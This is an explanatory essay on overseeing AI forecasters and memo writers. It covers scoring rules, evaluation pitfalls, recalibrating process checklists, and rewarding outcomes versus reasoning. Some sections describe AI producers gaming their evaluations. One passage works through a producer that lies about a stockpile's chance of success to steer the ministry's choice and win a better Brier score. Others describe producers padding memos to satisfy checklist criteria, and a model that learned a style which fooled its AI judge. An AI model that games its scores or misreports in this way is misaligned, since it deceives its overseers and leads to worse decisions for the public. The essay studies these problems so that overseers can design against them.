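| Flawed memo | The ministry buys the drug on a wrong price and needs it anyway | The ministry buys the drug on a wrong price and it expires unused |

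An overseer who sees only the result can't tell the rows apart. Suppose advice from a sound memo works out 70% of the time and advice from a flawed one 50%. If the ministry starts at even odds that a memo is sound, one good result raises that probability to 58%, and one bad result lowers it to 38%. A good result provides about as much evidence as five clean spot-checks of a 40-claim memo, but it arrives more than a year later. The ministry would need seven good results in a row to be more than 90% confident in a producer.

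### Why honest probabilities score best

A forecast of 30% isn't wrong if the shortage comes, or right if it doesn't. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 1), gives the producer a reason to state the probability it really believes. If it believes *p* and reports *q*, it expects an average score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

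The producer can't affect *p*(1 − *p*), and (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when it reports *p*. Lower scores are better, so the producer does best by reporting what it believes, and a score with this property is called proper. A producer that believes 30% has an expected score of 0.21 if it says 30%, 0.25 if it says 10% and 0.30 if it says 0%.

The overseer can easily remove the incentive to report honest probabilities if it uses the score in the wrong way. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that a bonus has to be proportional to a proper score, because a bonus for passing a threshold rewards something else. If the ministry renewed the producer's contract only for a score below 0.05, a producer who honestly reported 30% could never qualify, since its score would be either 0.09 or 0.49. It would instead report 20%, score 0.04 if there is no shortage, and expect renewal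 70% of the time.

Awarding a prize only to the winner similarly distorts forecasts. In a forecasting tournament with one prize, players in second or third place near the end have a reason to make forecasts bolder than their beliefs. An overseer who tries ten producers and keeps the one with the best score creates the same incentive.

The Brier score also barely penalizes understating the risk of rare disasters. If an epidemic has a 1% chance and the producer reports 0.01%, the producer's expected Brier score gets only about 1% worse. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, takes the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. With this score, the same understatement makes the expected loss about 65% larger. A ministry worried about unlikely catastrophes should prefer the logarithmic score.

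### How many forecasts it takes

Differences in skill affect forecasters' scores little compared with luck. A forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off scores, on average, only 0.01 worse per question than one who knows the true probabilities. MacKay calculates that when the true probabilities are near 50%, the weaker forecaster has a 16% chance of getting the better score after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400.

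In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so the ministry would have to ask two producers the same questions and compare their scores. Let δ be the true average difference between their Brier scores and σ the standard deviation of the difference on a single question. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% level, the ministry needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

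independent questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula of this kind for comparing language models. With δ = 0.02 and σ = 0.15, *n* is about 440. With a true difference of 0.01, it is about 1,770.

A difference of 0.02 is realistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) reports that the best language model the institute had tested scored 0.101, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081. If each of the ministry's memos contains one dated forecast, the ministry would need 440 memos from each producer to detect a gap that large. With 100 memos from each, it could reliably detect only differences of 0.042 or more.

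MacKay won a departmental 2010 World Cup prediction tournament by a margin of 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that the win was probably luck.

### Five ways outcomes mislead

Even 440 forecasts may be too few, because real questions are seldom independent. If the ministry asks for ten forecasts about one epidemic, a single surprise can make most of them wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between the score differences within each group of ten, 440 questions carry as much information as 119 independent ones, so the ministry needs about 1,630. Forecasts of AI progress may be correlated in this way. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did. Some experts regard these misses as one large correlated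 failure, while others suspect that extrapolating from history works badly in this field.

Outcomes also take time to arrive, and an overseer who doesn't wait for all of them gets a biased sample. Suppose the ministry has 100 forecasts that each give a 30% chance of a shortage by the end of 2027, and 30 shortages will occur, evenly spread over the period. Halfway through, 15 questions have resolved, all of them "yes", because no question can resolve "no" before the deadline. The forecasts look far too low, although 30% was exactly right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of scoring.

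The same paper describes a subtler bias in back-tests, in which an AI system "forecasts" events that have already happened. If a company closed in 2024, newspapers wrote little about it in 2025, so a program that generates questions from the 2025 news will rarely ask about it. A question about a company is therefore evidence that it survived. Forecasters who can choose their questions create another bias by picking easy ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) dealt with that by comparing each forecaster's score with other people's scores on the same question.

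Back-tests can give hundreds of results in a day, but the answers may already be in the model's training data. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably date their own knowledge. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to answer 120 resolved questions from memory, and it got 69.2% right. When they removed the 65 questions that had opened before the end of its training data, its accuracy on the rest was 52.7%. This implies that it answered about 83% of the removed questions correctly. Some of those may have been easier, but a ministry that relied on the 69.2% figure would have overrated the model.

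Search engines can also reveal the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a search restricted to dates before 6 January 2021, when a crowd stormed the US Capitol. The search returned an article about how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of what happened that day. A more recently trained model may also have an advantage, even if its training data doesn't include the outcome. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, says of its own back-test that such a model has more information about the news of the period, so it can search more precisely.

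Finally, a forecast can change what it predicts. If the memo persuades the ministry to order extra supplies, the shortage may never come, and a good warning will look like a false alarm. If the memo leaks and pharmacies start hoarding, it may cause the shortage. The Brier score also gives a producer a reason to interfere, because the expected penalty is 0.21 when an event has a 30% chance and zero when the outcome is certain. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) mentions research on scoring rules that reward only interventions the overseer would welcome. A simpler precaution is to ask for forecasts of things the memo can't influence, such as the number of infections abroad.

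### How AI forecasters compare with people

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters matched the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every bot.

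In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and that the cup covers only four months. Ministries often need forecasts covering several years, and nobody has yet rigorously tested AI forecasters over that long a period.

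The comparison with superforecasters is less direct. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute says its adjustment for this grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas in teams they normally work differently and do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, but the objection is reasonable. It also argues that Metaculus professionals were still far ahead of the bots, but this no longer holds after the spring and summer results.

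Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found a more basic problem with the half of the benchmark whose questions come from forecasting platforms. Participants see the platform's current probability, or market price, before answering these questions. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly worse than they would have by submitting that price unchanged. None scored significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. The two entries at the center of the dispute came closest to doing so. On the Brier scale, the AI system from the company Cassi scored 0.022 better than the market price, and the superforecasters scored 0.017 better. The uncertainty around each figure is several times the difference between them, and the superforecasters' figure comes from only 57 resolved questions.

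A producer can therefore get a good Brier score with almost no reasoning by copying somebody else's forecast. GPT-4.5's forecasts on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, according to Good Judgment. MacKay's closest rival in 2010 also relied on other people's forecasts, submitting probabilities inferred from bookmakers' odds throughout. The ministry may not mind where an accurate forecast comes from, but if it wants to learn about the producer's reasoning, it should measure how much the producer's forecasts improve on the public ones available when it wrote the memo.

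### When the forecast depends on the decision

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than making them accurate. Decision-makers mostly want to know what will follow if they take a particular action. The memo might give the ministry a 60% chance of keeping deaths below some target with a stockpile and a 10% chance with emergency purchases. The ministry can follow only one course, so it will never learn whether the other forecast was any good.

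A producer can exploit this. Suppose it believes both figures and chooses its forecasts to get the best expected Brier score, and suppose the ministry will choose the option with the better forecast. If the producer is honest, the ministry buys the stockpile and the expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it instead gives the stockpile a 5% chance, the ministry makes emergency purchases and the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The lie improves the score because the likely failure of emergency purchases is easier to predict, and no outcome can expose the lie because nobody tries the stockpile. The ministry ends up with a 10% chance of success instead of 60%.

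Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, study this problem in decision markets, where experts forecast the effects of each possible action and a decision-maker then chooses one. Their solution has two parts. The decision-maker picks at random, giving every action some chance, and divides the resulting score by the chance that the chosen action had. If the ministry follows the better forecast 95% of the time, it multiplies the score by 1 ÷ 0.95 when it does so and by 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 when it doesn't. On average the producer then expects

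0.95 × (1 ÷ 0.95) × (score for one option) + 0.05 × (1 ÷ 0.05) × (score for the other),

which is the plain sum of the two scores. The probabilities cancel, so the producer can't gain by steering the decision. Honest forecasts give an expected total of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, and the lie about the stockpile raises it to 0.63.

The drawback is that the ministry must sometimes choose the option it expects to be worse. One time in twenty, it would go without a stockpile it believes would save lives, only to keep its adviser honest. It could make that chance smaller, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that small probabilities make the rewards highly variable and the worst-case losses large. At one in a hundred, the producer can lose up to 100 points on an unlucky forecast instead of 1.

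The lottery also works only if the producer believes the minister will follow it. The minister has a strong reason to ignore it when it picks the worse option, and a producer that foresees this will again expect to be scored only on the favoured option. Few governments would accept such a draw, or keep to it, for a grave decision that can't be repeated or reversed. It is much more acceptable for small, frequent choices. The ministry could randomly choose which of two reminder letters to send, or which hospitals get new stock first, as researchers do in trials.

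Some settings don't need a lottery. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) finds that a lender can always choose the most promising borrowers and still get honest forecasts, provided the forecasters are unsure who will receive a loan. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, also covers asking a single expert only for a recommendation. If the producer earned a point whenever the chosen option succeeded, it would do best to recommend the stockpile. But the ministry would not learn whether the chance of success was 60% or 11%, and an adviser with its own stake in the decision could still mislead it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with such advisers.

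A conditional forecast can also be honest and accurate but answer the wrong question. The ministry is more likely to buy the drug when an epidemic already looks serious, so deaths may well be higher in years when it buys. A forecast of more deaths "if the ministry buys" would then be right even though the drug saves lives. Choosing at random removes this confusion, because the state of the epidemic can't influence the choice. Astral Codex Ten reports that in a test about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. To measure how well AI systems predict cause and effect, the Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

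### Judging the reasoning by hindsight

An overseer can't tell from a correct forecast whether the producer had good reasons for it. Chi and colleagues built WorldReasoner, published in June 2026, to score forecasts and the reasoning behind them separately. For each of its 345 resolved questions, an AI system receives a simulated date in the past and can search only articles published before then. The system gives a probability, cites its sources and, in some settings, draws a causal graph, a diagram of the events it expects to lead to the outcome.

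After resolution, another AI system collects later articles, explains how the outcome came about and builds its own graph of dated events. These hindsight references supply the standard for two of the three scores:

- The outcome score is the share of correct answers, along with the Brier and logarithmic scores.
- The evidence score is the share of cited articles that also appear in the hindsight collection.
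- The reasoning score is the share of the five most influential events in the hindsight graph that the forecaster's graph also contains, with similar wording and a date within seven days.

The table gives averages for six models, leaving out questions that had opened before the end of a model's training data.

| Setting | Correct answers | Evidence score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 58.7% | – | – |
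| Memory and causal graph | 56.6% | – | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | 62.9% | – |
| Search and causal graph | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| Search until the day before resolution, and causal graph | 74.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |

Search helped accuracy most. Drawing a graph let Chi and colleagues see more of the reasoning but didn't improve the answers. The researchers suggest that models can find the relevant events and still fail to turn them into a sensible probability.

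Good evidence was only loosely linked to correct answers, so an overseer with only the outcome score would miss differences in the quality of evidence and reasoning. When models searched without drawing a graph, the evidence score averaged 63.7% for correct forecasts and 61.5% for incorrect ones. With a graph, the evidence score was 62.6% for correct forecasts and 48.0% for incorrect ones, and the reasoning score was 10.8% and 8.0%. One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cited slightly better sources when it was wrong.

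The reasoning scores are low partly because the test is strict. Matching events more loosely raised the 9.8% score to 14.2%. The hindsight graph can also include events from after the simulated date, which the forecaster had to predict rather than find.

The circularity is harder to fix. The system that builds the reference knows the outcome, so it looks for events that explain it. Suppose the memo carefully sets out why a shortage is unlikely and gives it a 30% chance. If no shortage occurs, the reference will largely repeat the memo's reasons, and the memo's reasoning will score well. If a shortage does occur, the reference will list its causes instead, and the same reasoning will score badly. The reasoning score then partly repeats the outcome score, so a correlation between them is weak evidence that better reasoning produced better forecasts.

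Chi and colleagues had human reviewers check the references. The reviewers accepted 68.3% of 492 events, rejected 23.0% for factual errors such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event, and left the rest undecided. But they did not check every causal link or the influence assigned to each event, which determines the five events that count. For 81 questions from a prediction market, the events and the market price pointed in the same direction 75.3% of the time. This agreement is limited evidence for the references, because market prices move towards the true answer as it becomes known, and the system that chose the events already knew it. Chi and colleagues describe the scores as agreement with hindsight, not as proof that the reasoning was valid.

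The ministry can avoid much of the circularity by marking the reasoning before the outcome is known. An expert could mark the memo now, using only the evidence currently available, and leave the marks with someone outside the ministry until 2028. The expert could also list which events would matter most if the shortage came and which would matter most if it didn't, so that nobody has to choose them after learning the outcome.

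## Correcting process scores with verified claims and outcomes

After 2027, the ministry can open the expert's sealed marks and compare them with what happened. It will learn little from one memo, because a single outcome depends so much on luck. But if it has kept the marks for several hundred memos, it can find out which criteria correlated with good advice and recalibrate the checklist.

### How to recalibrate a checklist

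The procedure has six steps.

1. The auditor records a separate mark for every criterion, with the date and the exact text it marked. A total of 0.9 doesn't reveal which point the memo lost.
2. The ministry waits for forecasts to resolve, or has its expert verify a random sample of claims, which takes weeks instead of years.
3. An analyst estimates how well each criterion predicts those results.
4. The analyst tests the new weights on memos that played no part in the estimate.
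5. The ministry adopts the new weights if they predict better than the old ones in that test, and otherwise keeps the old ones.
6. The auditor marks the next memos with the chosen weights, and the cycle starts again.

The ministry's checklist gives three points for citing a source for every figure and one for never contradicting a source. Suppose the expert has spot-checked 200 memos. In memos that cite a source for every figure, 95% of the checked claims were true, compared with 94% in the rest. In memos that never contradict their sources, 97% were true, compared with 89% in the rest. If the two criteria are unrelated, their weights should be about 1 to 8 instead of 3 to 1.

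Criteria usually overlap, so the analyst needs a regression, which estimates what each one adds when the others stay the same. With many criteria and few memos, a common choice is the LASSO, which picks the weights that minimise

sum of (result − predicted result)² + κ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights).

The second term penalises large weights, and a big enough κ sets the weights of uninformative criteria to exactly zero.

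The test in step 4 matters because some criteria will look useful by chance. If 60 criteria had nothing to do with accuracy, about three would still pass a significance test at the 5% level. The test memos should also cover different events from the memos used to fit the weights, because weights fitted to memos about one epidemic already contain information about its outcome.

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar procedure to the wording of criteria. The method searches for better instructions for an AI judge of other AI agents' work, selects the version that does best on validation data, and then uses it unchanged where no outcomes are available. If no new version beats the generic instructions it started with, it keeps those.

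### Sixty signs of good and bad reasoning

The best evidence that recalibrated weights can predict accuracy comes from human forecasters. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* lists 60 markers that earlier work had linked to good or bad judgement, such as using statistics from similar past cases, oversimplifying and expressing extreme confidence. GPT-4o scored each marker 0, 1 or 2 in 55,463 explanations that people had written for their forecasts in a geopolitical tournament between 2011 and 2015. The median explanation was 35 words long, and scoring all of them cost about $400.

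The researchers measured a forecast's accuracy by how much its Brier score beat that of the median of up to 11 preceding forecasts on the same question. To score a forecaster, they averaged these results over a season, including only people who had explained forecasts on at least ten questions. They fitted the weights with a LASSO and always tested them on questions or forecasters not used in the fit.

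The table gives the correlations with accuracy. The older text analysis used methods such as counting types of words. For the human ratings, other forecasters judged how useful an explanation was.

| Measure and data | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Markers, whole tournament | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older text analysis, whole tournament | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Markers, explanations with human ratings | 0.23 | 0.50 |
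| Human ratings, same explanations | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Markers, later study | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Human ratings, later study | 0.19 | 0.33 |

A correlation of 0.19 means that the markers account for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy between single forecasts. They account for 26% of the variation between forecasters, partly because luck averages out over many questions. Recalibrated marks on one memo would therefore be weak evidence of whether its forecast will come true, but a producer's average marks over a year would be a much better guide to how accurate that producer is.

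A forecaster's track record, where one exists, predicts their overall accuracy better than the markers do. When the researchers fitted the weights in one season and tested them in the next, the markers' correlation with forecasters' accuracy averaged 0.55, compared with 0.70 for accuracy in the previous season. For single forecasts, the markers did slightly better than past accuracy (0.16 against 0.13). Markers are most useful for a new producer with no resolved forecasts.

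They were also better at finding weak work than at finding the best. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by marker score. Average accuracy improved by 0.09 on the Brier scale from the lowest group to the third lowest, but by only 0.01 within the middle third and 0.02 within the top third. For forecasters the gains were spread more evenly, but the largest was again at the bottom. The ministry could reasonably send a memo back for a very low score, but it should not expect to find the best of several good drafts by comparing their scores.

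Human ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length had almost no relationship with the accuracy of single forecasts. The comparison between people and markers is not quite fair, because GPT-4o received each forecast along with its explanation, while the human raters received only the explanation. The raters therefore couldn't judge the marker with the largest weight, which was whether the forecast and explanation agreed. The difference between 0.50 and 0.40 for forecasters could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.097).

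In the later study, the researchers applied the weights, without refitting, to 42,809 explanations by different people answering different questions. Those questions resolved in summer 2025, long after GPT-4o's training data ended. The correlations were only a little lower than in the tournament. Human ratings did slightly better than the markers on single forecasts this time, though the ratings still correlated with explanation length (0.53).

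These are all correlations between accuracy and what people chose to write down, which may leave out their real reasons. More importantly for an overseer, nobody wrote the tournament explanations to satisfy the markers, because the researchers settled on the list of markers about ten years after the tournament's final season began. The study therefore doesn't show that these correlations would hold if a producer trained against the score.

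Some of the weights would be easy to exploit. In the fit for forecasters, agreeing with a teammate and calling an outcome inevitable or impossible both raised a person's score, while causal reasoning lowered it. These habits may have helped identify good forecasters in that tournament, but a producer could add the first two to any memo with one sentence.

### Correcting an average with a few deep checks

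If the ministry only wants to know how good a producer's reports are on average, it doesn't need better weights. It can keep the cheap process score and measure how wrong it is on a random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning model. For an average, the formula is

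corrected average = average process score of all reports + average of (verified score − process score) in the sample,

where the verified score is the one the expert gives, on the same scale, after checking a report in full.

Suppose 1,000 reports have an average process score of 0.80. The expert checks 50 of them, chosen at random. Those 50 average 0.82 by process score but 0.70 by verification, so the process score is 0.12 too high on average. The corrected average for all 1,000 is therefore 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

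The 50 verified scores alone would have given an estimate of 0.70. The corrected estimate is lower because the process scores suggest that the sample was slightly better than the rest. It can also be more precise. If the standard deviation is 0.25 for the verified scores and 0.15 for the errors, the 95% interval narrows from about 0.63–0.77 to about 0.64–0.72.

The method doesn't assume that the process score is accurate or unbiased. A poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The overseer can also choose how much to rely on the score by multiplying every process score in the formula by a number between 0 and 1, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains. The estimate is 0.68 at 1, 0.69 at 0.5, and 0.70 at 0, where the scores drop out. Any number fixed in advance gives the right answer on average, and *PPI++* (2023) describes how to find a suitable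 one automatically.

Process scores help more when they correlate more strongly with the verified scores. With the best multiplier and a correlation of 0.9, the 50 checks in the example are as informative as about 217 checks alone. With a correlation of 0.5, they are as informative as about 66, and with 0.19, the figure for markers and single forecasts, only about 52. At a correlation of 0.19, relying fully on the process scores by using a multiplier of 1 would make the 50 checks only as informative as about 31 alone, if the two kinds of score had the same spread.

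A ministry that treated all 1,000 process scores as if the expert had verified them would be far too confident. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who plan a study this way collect too few careful measurements.

The sample has to be random because the formula assumes that the unchecked reports have the same average error as the checked ones. Suppose the expert had checked 50 reports that an adversarial auditor flagged, and found their process scores 0.30 too high on average. The formula would give 0.50, although the other 950 reports might be much better. If the producer chose the reports, the estimate would probably be too high. The ministry can still check important reports more often if it knows each report's chance of selection and weights each error by 1 divided by that chance. A report with a 4% chance then counts five times as much as one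 with a 20% chance.

Each producer also needs its own sample. Suppose a second producer's reports average 0.75, but the expert finds that their scores are just 0.02 too high. Its corrected average is 0.73, so it is better than the first producer, whose process scores were higher. The ministry needs a new sample after a developer retrains a producer, because retraining can change how much the score overrates it.

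The correction applies to the average, not to any single report. Subtracting 0.12 from every score would leave the ranking of the reports unchanged, so training on the corrected scores would reward the same habits as before. To change what the producer learns, the ministry has to change the criteria or their weights.

### Why new weights become new targets

The producer then adapts to the new weights. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) gives an example of a reasonable-looking score going wrong in training. Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, using GPT-4o-mini to score its reasoning. The model often learned to think aloud informally, which suggests that the judge mistook a questioning style for careful thought. That style might well have predicted careful work before anyone rewarded it. Two other AI judges preferred the reasoning of a model trained with a fixed program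 that checked intermediate claims.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much weight an overseer should give to a score that producers can inflate. In their model,

score = natural score + *m* × β × gaming ability.

The overseer wants to know the natural score, which is what the work would earn if nobody tried to raise it. The overseer estimates it as the observed score times a weight, β, plus a constant. The parameter *m* measures how easy gaming is. Because producers differ in gaming ability, which the overseer can't see, a high score may come from good work or from skilful gaming. A larger β makes the problem worse by giving producers more reason to game.

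Suppose *m* is 1, and natural score and gaming ability are uncorrelated and vary equally. Measured so that ignoring the score costs 1, the overseer's average squared error is then

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from understating real differences, and the second is the error from gaming. An analyst with data only from before anyone gamed the score would set β to 1, because the score was perfectly accurate then. Once producers respond, the error is 1, which is no better than ignoring the score.

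Data collected under any weight β supports a new weight of 1 ÷ (1 + β²), so the analyst now recalibrates to 0.5. Gaming falls, the score becomes more informative, and the next recalibration raises the weight to 0.8. The next two weights are 0.61 and 0.73, and the weights settle at about 0.68, where the data supports the weight already in use and the error is 0.32.

The error is lowest, at 0.29, when the weight is 0.59 rather than 0.68. Because 0.68 was the best fit to the scores, a slightly smaller weight barely reduces accuracy for a given set of scores, but it noticeably reduces gaming. Frankel and Kartik therefore recommend that the overseer commit to giving the score less weight than the data supports. This commitment is hard to keep because new data will keep supporting a higher weight. At a weight of 0.59, a new regression would give 0.74, and a ministry that switched to that weight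 would bring the gaming back.

In this example, most of the benefit comes from ordinary recalibration, which cuts the error from 1 to 0.32. Reducing the weight further cuts the remaining error by only another 9%. As long as natural score and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best weight is at most about a fifth lower than the weight recalibration converges to. The gain from this further reduction can be much larger when the producers with the worst work are also the best at gaming.

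In the model, gaming is pure waste, but a producer that adds a missing cost range to earn a checklist point has improved the memo. If the overseer cares enough about the ability that raises the score, the recommendation can reverse. The argument also requires the producer to respond to this particular overseer. If the ministry buys advice from an AI model that a developer trained for thousands of customers, changing the checklist weights won't change how the AI writes, so the ministry might as well use the weights that predict best.

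Frankel and Kartik study a single score, but they note that Ball found a similar result for several scores at once, under certain conditions. To apply the idea to a checklist, the ministry needs to know which criteria are easiest to game. It could have an AI system rewrite old memos to satisfy each criterion without opening any new sources, and see how far the marks rise. If this raises "discusses an objection" from 50% to 95% but hardly changes "never contradicts a source", the first criterion should get less weight than the regression gives it, while the second can keep roughly the same weight.

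### Training on outcomes alone

An overseer could avoid these problems by dropping process scores and rewarding only accurate forecasts. *Future-as-Label* (2026) takes this approach, applying reinforcement learning to questions about the future and rewarding the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and 100,000 machine-generated ones. The reward was the negative Brier score. On 1,265 later questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190 when the researchers combined seven of its forecasts. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and the market price scored 0.151.

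The reward measured only accuracy, and the writing got worse. With a standard training method, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Turtel and colleagues attribute these extreme forecasts to a step that rescales the rewards for each question, which hides how large the penalty for a confident mistake is. Removing the step cut their share to 7.9%, but some answers then switched between English and Chinese or broke up into fragments.

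Although the project was built around outcomes, the researchers added a simple process score when training on the larger set of questions. It penalized nonsense, stray foreign text and missing explanations, and gave a small bonus for a good explanation. This made both problems less common.

Later work suggests the method scales. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the forecasting company Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward. On a scale where 0 means always answering 50% and 100 means perfect foresight, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the leading general models it was compared with. Without the company's research summaries and forecasting tools, it gained only 3 points.

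The choice of scoring rule also makes some difference. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five rules under otherwise identical training. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best calibration, meaning its stated probabilities came closest to how often the events happened.

Questions about the news are easy to produce in bulk, but ensuring their quality is harder. For one comparison, *AlphaBet* (2026) generated 52,183 questions from newspaper and broadcast articles. *Curating the Future* found that training on such questions without careful selection made forecasts worse.

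Only one of the 40 claims in the health ministry's antiviral memo is a forecast, so a reward for forecasting accuracy would not penalise the false claim about hospital stays unless it made the 30% forecast less accurate. Outcome training may still improve honesty indirectly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that this training reduced invented answers on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. But a good forecast can come with false reasons, and the ministry needs true reasons to decide how much to buy and for whom.

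### Training on reasoning alone

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a process score stays useful when a model is trained on it. They trained a 35-billion-parameter forecasting model on marks for its reasoning, without ever rewarding it for being right. They had found that single outcomes were a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. In 150 attempts at live questions, leading AI agents picked the correct outcome about as often when their reasoning contained an error as when it didn't.

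Their model does its research in stages. After each stage, it writes a summary of its evidence and current probabilities, clears everything else from its working memory and continues from the summary. An AI judge marks each stage on 15 criteria covering the search, evidence, inferences, probabilities and summary. A serious fault, such as an invented fact, replaces the whole mark with −1, so the model can't make up for it with easy points on other criteria.

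The table gives Brier scores on ForecastBench and on a set of Polymarket questions. PPO and GRPO are two common training algorithms. In the ordinary setup, the model keeps everything in memory and gets one mark for the whole attempt. In the staged setup, it first learns from examples how to write the summaries.

| Set-up and training | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
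| Ordinary, untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Ordinary, reasoning marks (PPO) | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Ordinary, reasoning marks (GRPO) | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Staged, examples only | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Staged, reasoning marks (PPO) | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Staged, reasoning marks (GRPO) | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Market price | – | 0.134 |

The best result, 0.151, is a large improvement on the model's score of 0.192 before training on reasoning marks. This is direct evidence, which the tournament study could not provide, that optimising a process score can make forecasts more accurate.

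The evidence is not yet strong. If the difference between two models' scores on a question has a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier sample-size example, the gain on ForecastBench is about four standard errors, or fewer if the questions are related. The two gains from reasoning marks in the staged set-up on Polymarket, 0.015 and 0.002, could easily be due to chance. GRPO did better than PPO in one set-up and worse in the other, so the benefit seems to depend on details of the training.

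The trained models wrote 14% and 24% more text per question than before, and some of that may be padding. The test measured forecasts, so we can't tell from it whether the explanations became more truthful.

### Rewarding people for process, outcomes or both

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the three kinds of reward in people. Nobody has compared them as directly for AI producers. The experiment ran during the final season of the tournament that later supplied the 55,463 explanations, and its 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions over ten months. After the same forecasting training, they were randomly assigned to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both in equal parts, with about a third in each group.

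Chang and colleagues had already recalibrated the process score. They used a LASSO on data from the three previous seasons to find the habits that best predicted accuracy, such as updating forecasts often, citing links and reading relevant news. These habits made up half of the score, and other forecasters' ratings of the explanations made up the rest. Participants learned how the researchers had built the score but not exactly which habits it counted.

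People rewarded for process nevertheless produced the worst forecasts. On a Brier scale from 0 to 2, the process group's average forecast scored 0.33, compared with 0.28 for the outcome group and 0.30 for the group rewarded for both. The outcome group's lead over the process group was larger on questions later in the season. The groups differed less when individuals' forecasts were scored separately, and on that measure the group rewarded for both did about as well as the outcome group.

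In all three groups, people who reported using the recommended practices more often were more accurate. This was true in the process group too, so the incentive does not seem to have removed the link between practice and accuracy. More likely, good forecasters tend to follow good practice, but paying people to follow it doesn't make them good forecasters. A ministry that recalibrates its checklist could make the same mistake if it rewards whatever its best producers happen to do.

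The process group did write more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of views, compared with 9.9% for the mixed group and 8.2% for the outcome group. In every group, 85% of these changes improved the reader's accuracy, and the average improvement was about the same. So rewarding process helped people share their knowledge but did not add to it.

These results come from one design for each kind of reward. The outcome group also had unusually good conditions for learning, with clear questions and new accuracy scores about three times a month. A developer can give an AI producer similar conditions by training it on thousands of resolved news questions, and can then base most of the reward on outcomes. The mixed group's results suggest that adding marks for reasoning need not reduce accuracy much. For the antiviral memo, only the expert's checks can provide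 feedback that quickly.
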